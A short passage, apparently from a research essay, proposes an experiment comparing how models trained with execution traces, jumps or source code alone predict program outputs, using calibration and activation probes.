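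Nobody appears to have tested these predictions by comparing the log loss or calibration of direct answers before and after trace training. An experimenter could train three copies of a model on the same programs, one with line-by-line traces, one with jumps and one with the source code alone. Each copy would then give a probability for every possible output of each new program, without writing out any steps.

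For programs like the five-line example, the total probability on even digits would show whether a copy had learned that 2y + 1 is odd. A copy that gives each odd digit a probability of about 20% has learned this but can't compute the output. If a copy gives the correct digit a probability of nearly 100%, a probe for the intermediate value 19 in its activations could help show whether it followed the loop or used the formula 8x + 7.
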